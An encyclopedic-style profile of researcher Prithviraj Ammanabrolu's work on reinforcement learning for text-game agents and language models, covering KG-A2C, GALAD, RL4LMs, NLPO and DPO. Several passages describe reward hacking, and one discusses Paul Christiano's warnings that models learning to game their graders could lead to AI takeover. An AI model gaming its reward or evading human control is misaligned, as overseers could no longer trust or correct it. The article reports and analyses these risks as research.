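# Prithviraj Ammanabrolu on reinforcement learning for aligning language agents

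## Career and stated views on AI

Prithviraj (Raj) Ammanabrolu is a computer scientist who studies language agents, which are AI systems that read text, act through text and see the results over many steps. He is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, where he leads the PEARLS Lab, and a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA. He mainly uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward. He applied it first to text games, which describe their world in words and take typed commands, and later to large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. In his papers, many of which students and colleagues led, he and his coauthors repeatedly argue that agents should learn language and acceptable conduct through interaction, that RL adds something that copying good examples does not, and that feedback should be detailed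 and personal.

### Career

Ammanabrolu did his doctorate at Georgia Tech with Mark Riedl, where his early papers were about machines that tell stories. *Improvisational Storytelling Agents* (2017), with Lara Martin as first author, dealt with programs that make up a story as they go along. By 2020 he was generating whole text games, with one paper on their quests and another on their worlds. In *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021), Ammanabrolu and Riedl argued that making a new game is a harder test of an agent's understanding than solving an existing one. An agent that solves every puzzle in a game may have understood it or may have memorised the rarer parts. To make a game, the agent must create quests whose steps follow from one another. For example, somebody must gather and mix the ingredients before a restaurant can serve cookies.

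His 2021 thesis, *Language Learning in Interactive Environments*, covers both playing and creating text games. In the abstract, which appears in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu*, he writes that an artificial player must remember a world it only partly sees, use common sense about how things work, and explore a huge number of possible commands while rarely earning points. He used knowledge graphs throughout to address these problems, which store facts as links between things (the lantern is in the living room, the living room is next to the kitchen).

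Ammanabrolu and Riedl based their case for learning language through games on a comparison with people, citing work in cognitive science on how people learn language, vision and motor skills more effectively through interactive media. They hypothesised that machines were still poor at communicating in pursuit of a goal partly because most language datasets are static, so nothing the model does changes what it reads next. LLMs have since learned fluent, context-sensitive language mostly from static text, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that fluency needs interaction. Pursuing a goal over many steps is a different skill, and the two had at least some evidence that interaction helps with it. In ALFWorld, a simulator that Shridhar and colleagues built, agents first learned household tasks as a text game and then carried out similar tasks in a visual environment. What they had learned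 from the text about where objects usually are and what one can do with them helped them to generalise.

After Georgia Tech, Ammanabrolu joined the Mosaic team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, where his work included RL4LMs, a software library for training language models with RL. He then worked for MosaicML, a startup unconnected with that team, which the data company Databricks bought in 2023. He joined the UC San Diego faculty in 2024 and stayed at Databricks part-time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE* (2024), he was leading an effort at Databricks to scale up training from human feedback for business customers. He left Databricks in June 2025, and the proceedings of the Wordplay Workshop (2025) list him as an organiser affiliated with UC San Diego and Nvidia.

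Ammanabrolu is one of the organisers of Wordplay, a recurring research workshop on language and games. It met at large machine learning and language conferences in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and in Bangkok in August 2024. The Bangkok workshop still presented interactive stories as the "learning environments of choice" for language tasks, in nearly the same words as the 2021 paper, but it also cited several studies that used such stories to test what LLMs could already do. Ammanabrolu's own group, PEARLS Lab, has also moved from using text games for training towards using them for testing. The most recent entry in its *Teach agents to operate in complex text-based simulations* is TALES, a 2025 suite of text games.

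### Reinforcement learning in a text game

Zork, a 1979 text adventure and the main example in the 2021 paper, illustrates how RL works. The game opens by describing an open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. This text is the *observation*. The agent answers with a *command*, such as "open mailbox", and the game responds that there is a leaflet inside. The *reward* is whatever the game adds to the score, which is nothing for most commands. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose a command based on the observation. It is now usually a neural network that gives each possible command a probability, perhaps 20 per cent for opening the mailbox and 5 per cent for walking north. Training means playing many games and, after each batch, adjusting the network so that commands that came before high scores become more probable.

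This is harder than it sounds for two reasons. The first is the size of the action space, the set of all commands open to the agent at one step. Zork recognises 697 words and winning requires commands of up to five words, so Ammanabrolu and Riedl put the number of possible commands at 697 to the fifth power, or about 164 trillion. The comparable figure in chess, Go or an Atari game is on the order of a hundred. Most of the possible Zork commands are nonsense, but an untrained agent cannot rule them out.

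The other difficulty is that rewards come late. Beneath the house in Zork is an unlit cellar where a monster called a grue eats anyone who arrives without a light. To get through, the player must already have picked up a lantern and lit it. A player who goes down without the lantern cannot go back for it, and the game becomes unwinnable. Yet the game awards no points for picking it up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes the lantern in one game out of ten and lights it in one out of ten of those. It then survives the cellar once in a hundred games, and only that game contains a reward from which it can learn that the lantern matters. Ammanabrolu and Riedl write that agents get stuck at such points because they do not see the right sequence of actions often enough for training to reinforce it.

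*Supervised fine-tuning* avoids the search by training the model to copy collected examples of good outputs. When the examples are records of actions, such as a skilled Zork player's commands, researchers also call it behaviour cloning.

Tasks outside games, such as replying tactfully to a customer, often have no score to learn from. Developers therefore ask people to judge a model's outputs, typically by choosing the better of two, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements as a number. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, that number replaces the game's score, and the rest of the procedure is much the same. However, the number is only a proxy for what people want. If raters slightly prefer long answers, a model can score higher by padding. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose.

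### The lab's programme

The PEARLS (Pragmatically Exploring Agents with Reinforced LanguageS) Lab divides its research into two parts on its home page. First, agents should gather people's preferences through feedback and align with them, which shapes "how" they carry out a task. Second, agents should build and use "neurosymbolic world models" to work out "what" to do next and "why". A world model represents how an environment responds to actions. A neurosymbolic one combines neural networks with explicit symbols, such as the facts in a knowledge graph, so the second part continues the thesis fairly directly.

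Ammanabrolu's group counts as feedback both what people tell an agent about how to improve and the effects the agent observes when it acts in its environment. UC San Diego mentions a cooking assistant as one use. The assistant should get from its world model the fact that onions need chopping before they go in the pan, but it needs the cook to tell it whether to explain every step or wait until asked, since that is a matter of taste.

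In the abstract of the Georgia Tech thesis, Ammanabrolu wanted agents to understand and generate relevant language "in service of achieving a goal". The lab's page repeats that sentence almost exactly but ends it with "in service of enabling more effective Human-AI collaboration". Preferences now come first on the lab's list, presumably because a collaborator has to find out what the other party wants, whereas a text game has a built-in goal and score.

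In most of his work, "align" means getting an agent to do a task the way the people concerned would like it done. In the text-game papers, it also includes not harming others along the way. Researchers who worry about AI takeover also use the word for the problem of whether a system more capable than its overseers would keep accepting their corrections at all. The lab's agenda neither mentions nor denies that problem, and much of the apparent disagreement between the two groups may come from using the same word for different problems.

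### Public remarks on safety and jobs

Ammanabrolu's most direct comment on the safety debate is a Bluesky post dated 1 June 2025. He complained that discussions of AI safety get reduced to the problem of aligning a "Machine God in a box", meaning a single all-powerful system that its makers try to keep confined. In the same post he accepted that preparing for worst cases is reasonable, so it would be wrong to count him among those who think the scenario is nonsense.

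Ammanabrolu seems to expect AI to have large effects. On 7 May 2025 he posted that he saw a high chance of most people becoming economically obsolete without a plan for the transition. His concern in that post is with livelihoods, and the harm he describes could come from systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

Ammanabrolu came closest to setting out a full position in "Navigating the Safety-Capability Spectrum when Teaching Agents with Feedback", a talk he gave in October 2025 on the final morning of a four-day workshop on AI agents held by the Montreal research consortium IVADO. The published programme gives the talk's title but no abstract. Tur (2025) summarises it in three sentences in *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety*. According to Tur, Ammanabrolu suggested that "levers" such as a model's priors (roughly, what it brings from earlier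 training), rewards and environments can reconcile safety with capability. He also presented his group's work as showing that fine-grained human feedback and lightweight reward models can align an agent without exhaustive supervision.

Other speakers at the workshop proposed different approaches. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke immediately before him, proposed "Scientist AI", a system that models the world and estimates risks but has no goals of its own, so there is no agent to lose control of. Bo Li and Andrea Bajcsy, again in Tur's summary, preferred guardrails around a model to changes in the model itself. Ammanabrolu keeps the agent and tries to make it safe during training. If that works, it would take the least effort of these options, since the same training would make the agent both useful and well behaved. It also depends the most on the reward being right, because a bad reward produces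 a badly trained agent, whereas a guardrail can catch one.

The evidence here is limited to two posts and a second-hand summary. Ammanabrolu does not appear to have given a probability of catastrophe or taken a public position on pausing or regulating AI development, and neither can be inferred from a complaint about the tone of a debate.

Paul Christiano is probably the most awkward opponent for the "Machine God" remark, because he helped to invent RLHF and for years expected AI to develop gradually and safely. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (February 2023), he told an audience of researchers that his subject was "a little bit on the crazier end". By September 2026 he was no longer apologetic. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the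 very near term", and reports that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. That November, he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading, because training rewards them for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people. This is reward hacking, a common problem in Ammanabrolu's own field, in systems capable enough for it to be dangerous. The argument does not depend on a godlike AI or one confined to a box. The word "irreversible" also matters, because learning from feedback assumes that one can make a mistake, notice it and try again. A Zork agent that walks into the cellar without a lantern can start another game, but a society that has lost control of its AI systems may get no second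 attempt, so the work has to be done beforehand.

The three-year figure is Christiano's judgement, and nobody has measured it. But the mechanism behind it is concrete enough that "Machine God in a box" seems a poor description of what the worried researchers now have in mind. Ammanabrolu could fairly answer that if the danger starts with badly specified rewards, research on better rewards and feedback is already work on the danger. Christiano would need to show that such research stops helping at some level of capability, for instance once a model can predict what its graders will miss. Ammanabrolu would need to show that methods tested on today's agents still work beyond that level, and Tur's account of the talk contains nothing on that question.

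## Teaching text-game agents what to do and what not to do

Ammanabrolu's text-game papers all deal with the enormous action space by narrowing it before the search begins. The agent should concentrate on commands that make sense given what it knows about the world and, in a later paper, on commands that people would find acceptable. The evidence for the first kind of narrowing is good, although the game software helped more, and the agent's own knowledge less, than the papers suggest. The evidence that an agent can behave acceptably without playing worse is weaker.

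### Jericho

Most of this work runs on Jericho, a research environment that Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Interactive Fiction Games*. It connects learning agents to text games written for people and passes on the game's score as the reward. Zork1, the first Zork game, has roughly 10^14 possible commands, but very few of them do anything. Hausknecht and colleagues illustrate this with the 240 billion four-word commands that a 700-word vocabulary allows. A game might recognize 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred, which the researchers call *valid actions*, would change anything in the current situation.

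Jericho offers two ways to reduce the number of possible commands. One is to use templates, which are commands with blanks, such as "put __ in __". Zork1 has 237 templates with up to two blanks each, which gives 237 × 697², or about 115 million commands. The other is to list the valid actions. Jericho builds this list by saving the game, trying a command, checking whether any object or location has changed, then restoring the save and trying the next command. Human players don't get this help. Hausknecht and colleagues call it a handicap and ask researchers to declare it.

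They compared several agents on 32 games. One that chose at random from a few basic commands averaged 1.8 per cent of the maximum score, and an RL agent that filled in templates averaged 6.1 per cent. Narrowing the choice helped a good deal. An RL agent that only had to choose from the list of valid actions, which was found by brute force, averaged 10.7 per cent.

### KG-A2C: a graph as memory and filter

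Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, tried to rely more on the agent's own memory to narrow its choice of actions. At each step, their agent, KG-A2C, receives a description of the room, a list of what it is carrying, its last command and the game's reply. Text-extraction software and a few hand-written rules turn these into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, which are stored in a graph. In Zork's living room, for example, a brass lantern sits on a trophy case, and the player may be carrying a glass bottle. The graph gains a link from "you" to the bottle and links from the lantern to "you" and to the room. If the agent goes down from the kitchen and arrives in the cellar, a rule records that the cellar is below the kitchen.

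A neural network then condenses the graph, the texts and the current score into one list of numbers, which the agent uses to pick a template such as "take __". It normally fills the blank with an object from the graph, so "troll" is unavailable if the agent has never come across one. Because games occasionally require a word that the player has not yet met, the agent can also choose from a few other words selected at random.

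Training uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the critic, estimates how many more points the agent can expect from a given situation. Training makes a command more probable if it turns out better than that estimate and less probable if worse. A separate training signal pushes the agent towards templates that appear in Jericho's list of valid actions and towards objects in its own graph.

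KG-A2C matched or beat the earlier template-filling agent on 23 of 28 games. In Zork1, it averaged 34 points out of 350, while the earlier agent averaged 9.9. For comparison, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht had ten people who knew the genre play Zork1 for the first time. Five got to about 40 points before a troll killed them, three died with 5 to 15, and two reached about 70.

The paper attributes the agent's performance to the combination of graph and templates. Its own ablations, which test the agent with parts removed, suggest that the gains came mostly from the templates and the valid-action list. An agent with no graph also reached about 34 points in *Zork1*, only slightly more slowly, while an agent that composed commands word by word managed only 8 points and one that trained without the valid-action list scored nothing. Across all 28 games, the paper's text reports that the full agent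 beat a version without the filter on ten and lost on six, but the scores in the appendix show nine wins and seven losses. In one of those losses, *Deephome*, the full agent scored 1 and the unfiltered agent scored 29.2. The graph helped modestly, but the list was indispensable, and an agent outside a game has no software that can try every option and undo it to produce such a list.

### Getting past the grue

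Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020), in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, improved the graph first. Their agent Q\*BERT fills it in by asking a language model the same questions at every step, such as "What is my current location?" and "What am I carrying?". They trained the model on question-and-answer pairs from other games. Q\*BERT learned faster than KG-A2C but finished with similar scores, including 33.6 points in Zork1.

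Both agents got stuck at the cellar, where the player needs a lantern that earned no points when they picked it up. The extended agent, MC!Q\*BERT, has two additions to deal with such bottlenecks. The first is a small extra reward whenever its graph gains a fact it has never held before, in this game or any earlier one. Each fact counts only once, so the agent cannot keep collecting the bonus by walking in and out of the same room. The second is a way to backtrack. If the agent neither scores nor earns the bonus for a set number of steps, it has probably hit a bottleneck, so it goes back through the states on its best run, latest first, and trains afresh from each until it finds a way to a higher score. The policy that got through joins a chain of policies, each covering one stretch of the game.

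With both additions, the agent's best score in Zork1 averaged 41.6, against 35 for KG-A2C and Q\*BERT, and it became the first learning agent to get past the grue. Without the bonus for new facts, it reached only 32, finding the quick points in the kitchen and cellar but never learning to bring the lantern. This is better evidence that the graph helps than anything in the KG-A2C paper, because here the graph is used to reward preparation that earns no points in the game.

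However, going back to an earlier state requires a game that can restart there and that responds in the same way each time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues say so in their appendix, and recommend comparing the agent only with others that make the same assumption. One such agent, an adaptation of the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, scored 31, so the ability to rewind does not explain the result by itself. The requirement does limit the method to settings where actions can be undone, which excludes tasks such as sending emails to customers.

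### Predicting what happens next

KG-A2C and Q\*BERT record what the agent has seen. A world model should also predict what a command will do. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) introduced JerichoWorld, a dataset for training and testing this ability. It has 24,198 examples from 27 games, plus 7,836 from nine games held out for testing. Each example pairs the on-screen text with the valid actions and with the true knowledge graph taken from the game's internal records. A model must predict the graph after a command and which commands would then have an effect.

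The first models were poor at both. The best one, which answered questions as Q\*BERT does, got about a third of the facts exactly right on the unseen games, and the only model tried on valid actions found 18 per cent of them. Extracting facts from text is also limited by what the text mentions. If a sword is in a locked chest, the true graph includes it, but the text does not mention it until somebody opens the chest, so until then a model can only guess from what chests usually contain.

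In a follow-up, *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021), the same two authors simplified the task by having their model, the Worldformer, predict only the facts that a command adds. If the player takes the lantern, the model only needs to predict that the player now has it. The old fact that the lantern is in the living room can then be removed automatically, since an object cannot be in two places. They report that this approach clearly beat earlier methods on unseen games.

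Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *How to Motivate Your Dragon*, taught characters in the fantasy game LIGHT to pursue quests by talking as well as acting. With the best pre-training, RL met both kinds of goal in 30 per cent of quests, compared with 15 per cent for behaviour cloning, but it did worse than behaviour cloning in two of the five set-ups. Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Stories Alive*, turned story plots into knowledge graphs and used them to guide a language model in writing new game worlds. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) combined the two ideas by training LIGHT characters on generated quests. HEX-RL, an agent by Xiangyu Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, uses its knowledge graph to explain why it chose a command. NLPO, an RL algorithm that masks unlikely tokens when a language model writes, reuses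 the idea of hiding unpromising options.

### GALAD: leaving out harmful commands

An agent can learn which commands work in a text game without learning which are decent. In Zork1, for example, the player earns points for breaking into the white house and taking what is inside. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark around such cases. Its 25 text games have labels in the source code that mark actions as good or bad, for the player or for others, on a three-point scale of severity.

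In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the benchmark to test an agent called GALAD. Its moral knowledge comes from Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. Given a situation and an action, Delphi outputs probabilities that the action is good, neutral or bad. Running Delphi at every step of every game would take too much computation, so GALAD uses it once, in advance, to train a command generator about a hundred times smaller.

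The generator learns by copying commands from records of people and expert programs playing other games. The ordinary loss for each example, L_seq, is large when the generator gives the recorded command a low probability, and training reduces it. GALAD multiplies that loss by a weight:

loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × L_seq

P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that situation, and λ is a constant that applies to every example. Suppose the player in the record types "attack thief", and the generator currently gives "attack" a probability of 0.5 and "thief" after it 0.2. Ignoring the marker that ends the command, L_seq is −ln(0.5 × 0.2), or about 2.3. If P(bad) is 0.9, the weight is 0.1 and the example contributes about 0.23 times λ. A harmless command with a P(bad) of 0.02 would have a weight of 0.98.

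The generator therefore gets little training on harmful commands and proposes them less often. It can still propose them, and if the records for a situation contain only harmful commands, the discount applies to all of them and has little effect. During play, the generator proposes up to 40 commands, and an RL policy learns which of them earn points. The policy doesn't need to balance points against morality, because most of the moral training happens in the generator before RL begins.

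Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran each agent from five starting points in each of the 25 games, with five random seeds. CMPS, the best agent from the original benchmark, uses policy shaping, which means that during play it marks down commands that a smaller moral model classifies as immoral. CMPS+ also trains CMPS's command generator on the JerichoWorld records. The lower half of the table shows variants of GALAD.

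| Agent | Harm score | Completion (%) | Harm per unit of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with the true labels (oracle) | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

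The abstract reports a 25 per cent cut in the frequency of harmful behaviour, but that is the fall in harm per unit of completion, from 0.44 to 0.33. Raw harm fell from 1.48 to 1.26, or about 15 per cent. One reason to adjust for completion is that an agent that gets further has more chances to do harm, but the raw figure is the one that measures the frequency of harmful acts.

The results behind the average also varied widely between games. GALAD was less harmful than CMPS in twelve games, more harmful in twelve and equally harmful in one. Nearly all of the net improvement came from *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork1*.

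In CMPS+, better knowledge of which commands work raised completion slightly but raised harm by 46 per cent. (The paper's text gives the increase as 31 per cent, apparently because it was divided by the larger number.) The first kind of narrowing can evidently work against the second, because an agent that knows more about what is possible also knows more ways to do damage.

### Whether good conduct costs competence

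Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that agents can behave less harmfully without losing competence, and that penalties during training are the wrong way to achieve this. The reward-shaping result seems to support them. Subtracting points for bad behaviour cut completion by a third and left the agent more harmful than plain GALAD. But the two shaping variants used a version of Delphi with under a billion parameters, because the full model was too slow to run during play. The oracle also used policy shaping, but with the benchmark's own labels in place of Delphi's guesses, and harm fell to 0.45. No real agent will have those labels, but the result suggests that inaccurate moral judgements are a bigger problem than the difficulty of pursuing two aims at once.

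The oracle also gives a rough estimate of how much game progress an agent loses by acting more safely. It did 64 per cent less harm than GALAD and completed only 6 per cent less of the games.

The paper reports that the agent trained to prefer bad actions did worse than GALAD and CMPS "across all metrics", and infers that decent behaviour sometimes helps an agent make progress. But this agent's completion was slightly higher than that of CMPS, at 3.49 per cent against 3.39. It did fall short of GALAD, though this may be because a generator that discounts harmless commands gets less practice at walking north and opening doors, which every game requires.

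The labels are another source of doubt. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the game's label on whether an action was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but matched the full label, including target and severity, only 24 per cent of the time. This is partly because the labels don't depend on context, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. The researchers responded by dropping severity and target from their main scores. Noisy labels affect every agent in the table and may not change the ranking, but they make a 15 per cent difference hard to interpret.

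Delphi drew strong criticism when it went online in 2021. Users found that rewording a question could change the verdict, and Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in principle to automating moral judgement from crowdworkers' opinions. Delphi's makers replied that it was a research prototype for describing people's judgements and should not be used to give advice. GALAD is a fairly safe use by that standard, since Delphi only needs to rate an action like stabbing someone below one like opening a window. The GALAD paper also acknowledges that the training data lean heavily towards Western norms. Once those norms are in the generator, they are hard to inspect because commands the agent never proposes do not appear in the record of play.

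The most serious limitation is that all of these agents played very poorly. The best completed less than 4 per cent of the games, so the results say little about whether safety conflicts with competence. Language models have since made many of the early methods unnecessary, because they already know which actions make sense, such as opening a mailbox. When the TALES suite came out in 2025, the best models did well on simple generated games but scored under 15 per cent on those written for people. Models have improved so much since then that this score is mainly of historical interest.

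Tool-using agents are a better test, because they can already do useful work. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) scored agents from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness across 144 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but does not say by how much. A small open model guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

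Plaut trained four open models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other, and on both at once. The training method was direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Across these versions, higher safety scores went with lower helpfulness scores, and a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Models trained on both at once followed the same trend.

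This is evidence against any general claim that making agents safer leaves them just as helpful, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied training examples, scored at least 2.5 on both measures, so an agent can be both safe and helpful. Plaut's training did not achieve this, perhaps because the combined set had far fewer examples. The study also covers only one benchmark and four models well behind the state of the art, and it did not try GALAD's approach of changing which actions an agent considers.

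One of Plaut's results does favour GALAD's order, in which moral training comes before task training. When safety training came first, 84 per cent of its gains survived later helpfulness training, whereas safety training wiped out nearly all the gains from earlier helpfulness training. The models that learned safety first were still less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone.

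## Whether language models need reinforcement learning or only examples

Ammanabrolu has argued since 2022 that RL gives language models something that copying examples does not. His papers support this best when RL follows supervised fine-tuning. They give much weaker evidence that RL can replace examples, and in some of their results, training on examples does better.

### Early doubts

Before ChatGPT, many researchers thought RL was a poor fit for language. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation systems trained first on human translations and then with RL, which rewarded them for matching a reference translation. RL can only reinforce words that the model tries, and a trained translation system nearly always tries the same few. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens (words or pieces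 of words), the researchers gave one token the highest reward and ran RL for 100,000 steps. That token became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps.

In Choshen and colleagues' real translation system, the right token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it wasn't already first. RL improved the translations only slightly, from 30.31 to 30.73 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Giving every output the same reward also made likely tokens more likely, so they suspected that some of the gains from RL had nothing to do with the reward.

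Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They moved a translation system to transcribed talks, an unfamiliar kind of text where it had more to learn. Its BLEU score stayed at 20.35 with a constant reward but rose to as much as 27.1 with informative rewards. In a separate experiment on familiar text, they also got low-ranked tokens to move up. However, ordinary fine-tuning on reference translations reached 29.4, so examples still worked better when they were available.

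### RL4LMs and NLPO

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, tried to make RL practical for text. They released the RL4LMs library, a benchmark called GRUE and the NLPO algorithm (natural language policy optimization). They treat writing as a game in which each move adds one token. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action space is the model's whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. A score usually arrives only when the text is complete, and the training reward subtracts a penalty from it:

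adjusted reward = R − β × KL

R is the score. The KL penalty measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually the same model before RL, and β sets the weight of that penalty. For a single token, the penalty is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. Suppose the original model gave "superb" a probability of 0.01 at one point in a film review and the trained model gives it 0.10. The penalty for choosing it is ln 10, or about 2.3, so a β of 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.23. Without this deduction, a model rewarded for sounding positive could end up writing little except "superb".

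NLPO builds on PPO, a common RL algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the size of the action space was a main cause of unstable training. NLPO therefore hides unlikely tokens, much as KG-A2C and GALAD had narrowed the choice of commands in text games. It does this with a mask built from a recent copy of the policy, which it refreshes periodically. At each step, the mask keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and p is 0.9. The top two add up to 0.80 and the top three to 0.92, so the mask keeps three tokens and the model cannot choose the other two during that step of training.

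Choshen and colleagues had worried that RL explores too few tokens, and NLPO's mask makes it explore even fewer. Restricting exploration only makes sense if the starting model already ranks good tokens highly. Ramamurthy and colleagues accept this and warn that with a poor starting model, the mask removes the wrong tokens.

### What GRUE showed

GRUE has seven tasks: finishing a film review positively, writing a sentence from given words, summarising news, describing data in a table, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and making small talk. The film-review results show the main effects. Sentiment scores run from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a standard language model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

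| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

RL clearly beat supervised training here, but it had the advantage of being rewarded by the same sentiment classifier that scored the test, while the supervised model only learned to imitate positive reviews. NLPO's mask mattered much less than the KL penalty. NLPO beat PPO by 0.009 but fell slightly behind it when both were applied after supervised training. Without the KL penalty, both algorithms reached sentiment scores of about 0.85 by writing less natural text, so the mask did not prevent reward hacking.

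Ramamurthy and colleagues write in their abstract that RL techniques are "generally better than supervised methods" at aligning models with human preferences. Their summary table supports this only if "RL techniques" includes RL after supervised training. By automatic measures, RL alone beat supervised training on two of the seven tasks, film reviews and small talk, and the combination beat it on six. Human raters judged five of the tasks. They preferred RL alone to supervised training on two, and the combination to supervised training on three. On the task of writing a sentence from given words, the combination beat supervised training by automatic measures but not in the human ratings. The researchers suggest this may be reward hacking that the measures missed.

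Supervised training helped most where the original model was weakest. On the sentence-writing and table tasks, the KL penalty kept the policy close to an original model that could barely do them, and RL alone taught the policy to repeat parts of its input. This fits the earlier finding that RL works only when the model is already fairly likely to produce good outputs.

RL seemed to need less data than supervised training. On film reviews, RL with a reward learned from sentiment labels produced better results than supervised training with five times as many examples, and labelling a review is easier than writing one. This is the paper's best evidence for RL by itself, but it comes from one task with an unusually simple reward.

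Ramamurthy and colleagues also tried RLHF, with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of sentences. Raters preferred this model's sentences in 682 comparisons, or about 54 per cent, against 587 for a model whose reward was METEOR, a measure of word overlap. Both models had been through supervised training and RL, so the result supports human feedback over an automatic measure but does not compare RL with training on examples alone.

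### DPO and the return of RL

RL4LMs and NLPO did not last long. The last dated update on the Allen Institute for AI's *RL4LMs* page is from November 2022. According to pt-edge, an index of AI software, nobody had changed the code since March 2024, although 2,382 GitHub users had starred it by April 2026. Ammanabrolu's own group has moved on to other tools. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) uses a newer library, veRL, and compares four RL algorithms without mentioning NLPO. Larger models probably reduced the need for NLPO's mask, since they already assign little probability to nonsense.

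A bigger challenge came in 2023 from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in Plaut's safety experiments, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues designed as a replacement for RL. It starts from a known fact about the KL penalty. For any reward and any β, the best possible policy is

best policy ∝ original policy × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the original model writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. If β is 0.5, B's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.65. The original model acts as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, which is why Korbak and Perez argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) for dropping the RL description.

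Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula. If a policy is the best one for some reward, comparing it with the original model shows how much higher that reward is for one reply than another. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward is higher for the reply that people preferred. The model doesn't have to write anything during training. DPO takes a few lines of code with Hugging Face's *trl* library, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. When Hamish Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 compared DPO with PPO that year, PPO did slightly better, by up to 2.5 points in mathematics, but better preference data made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

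DPO usually learns from a fixed set of replies, while RL can make new attempts. This is useful when a computer can check the results, such as mathematics answers or programs that must pass tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that RL with such checks had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without any supervised fine-tuning first. Soon afterwards, Lambert wrote in *Experiments in Scaling Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that interest in RL "may be at an all time high", and described work at Ai2 to scale up the same method for its own models. *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, a talk from his newsletter Interconnects, attributes the revival to much better infrastructure than in the early days of RLHF. The old claim that RL is too unstable for language is wrong, since RL is now a standard stage in training the leading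 models.

Examples are still useful, however. DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, on some before RL, partly because the output of the version trained without them was hard to read and mixed languages. It also found that a 32-billion-parameter model did better after learning to copy R1's solutions than after RL of its own, scoring 72.6 per cent against 47 on the same competition, though RL had helped R1 to find those solutions.

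### Agents in ScienceWorld

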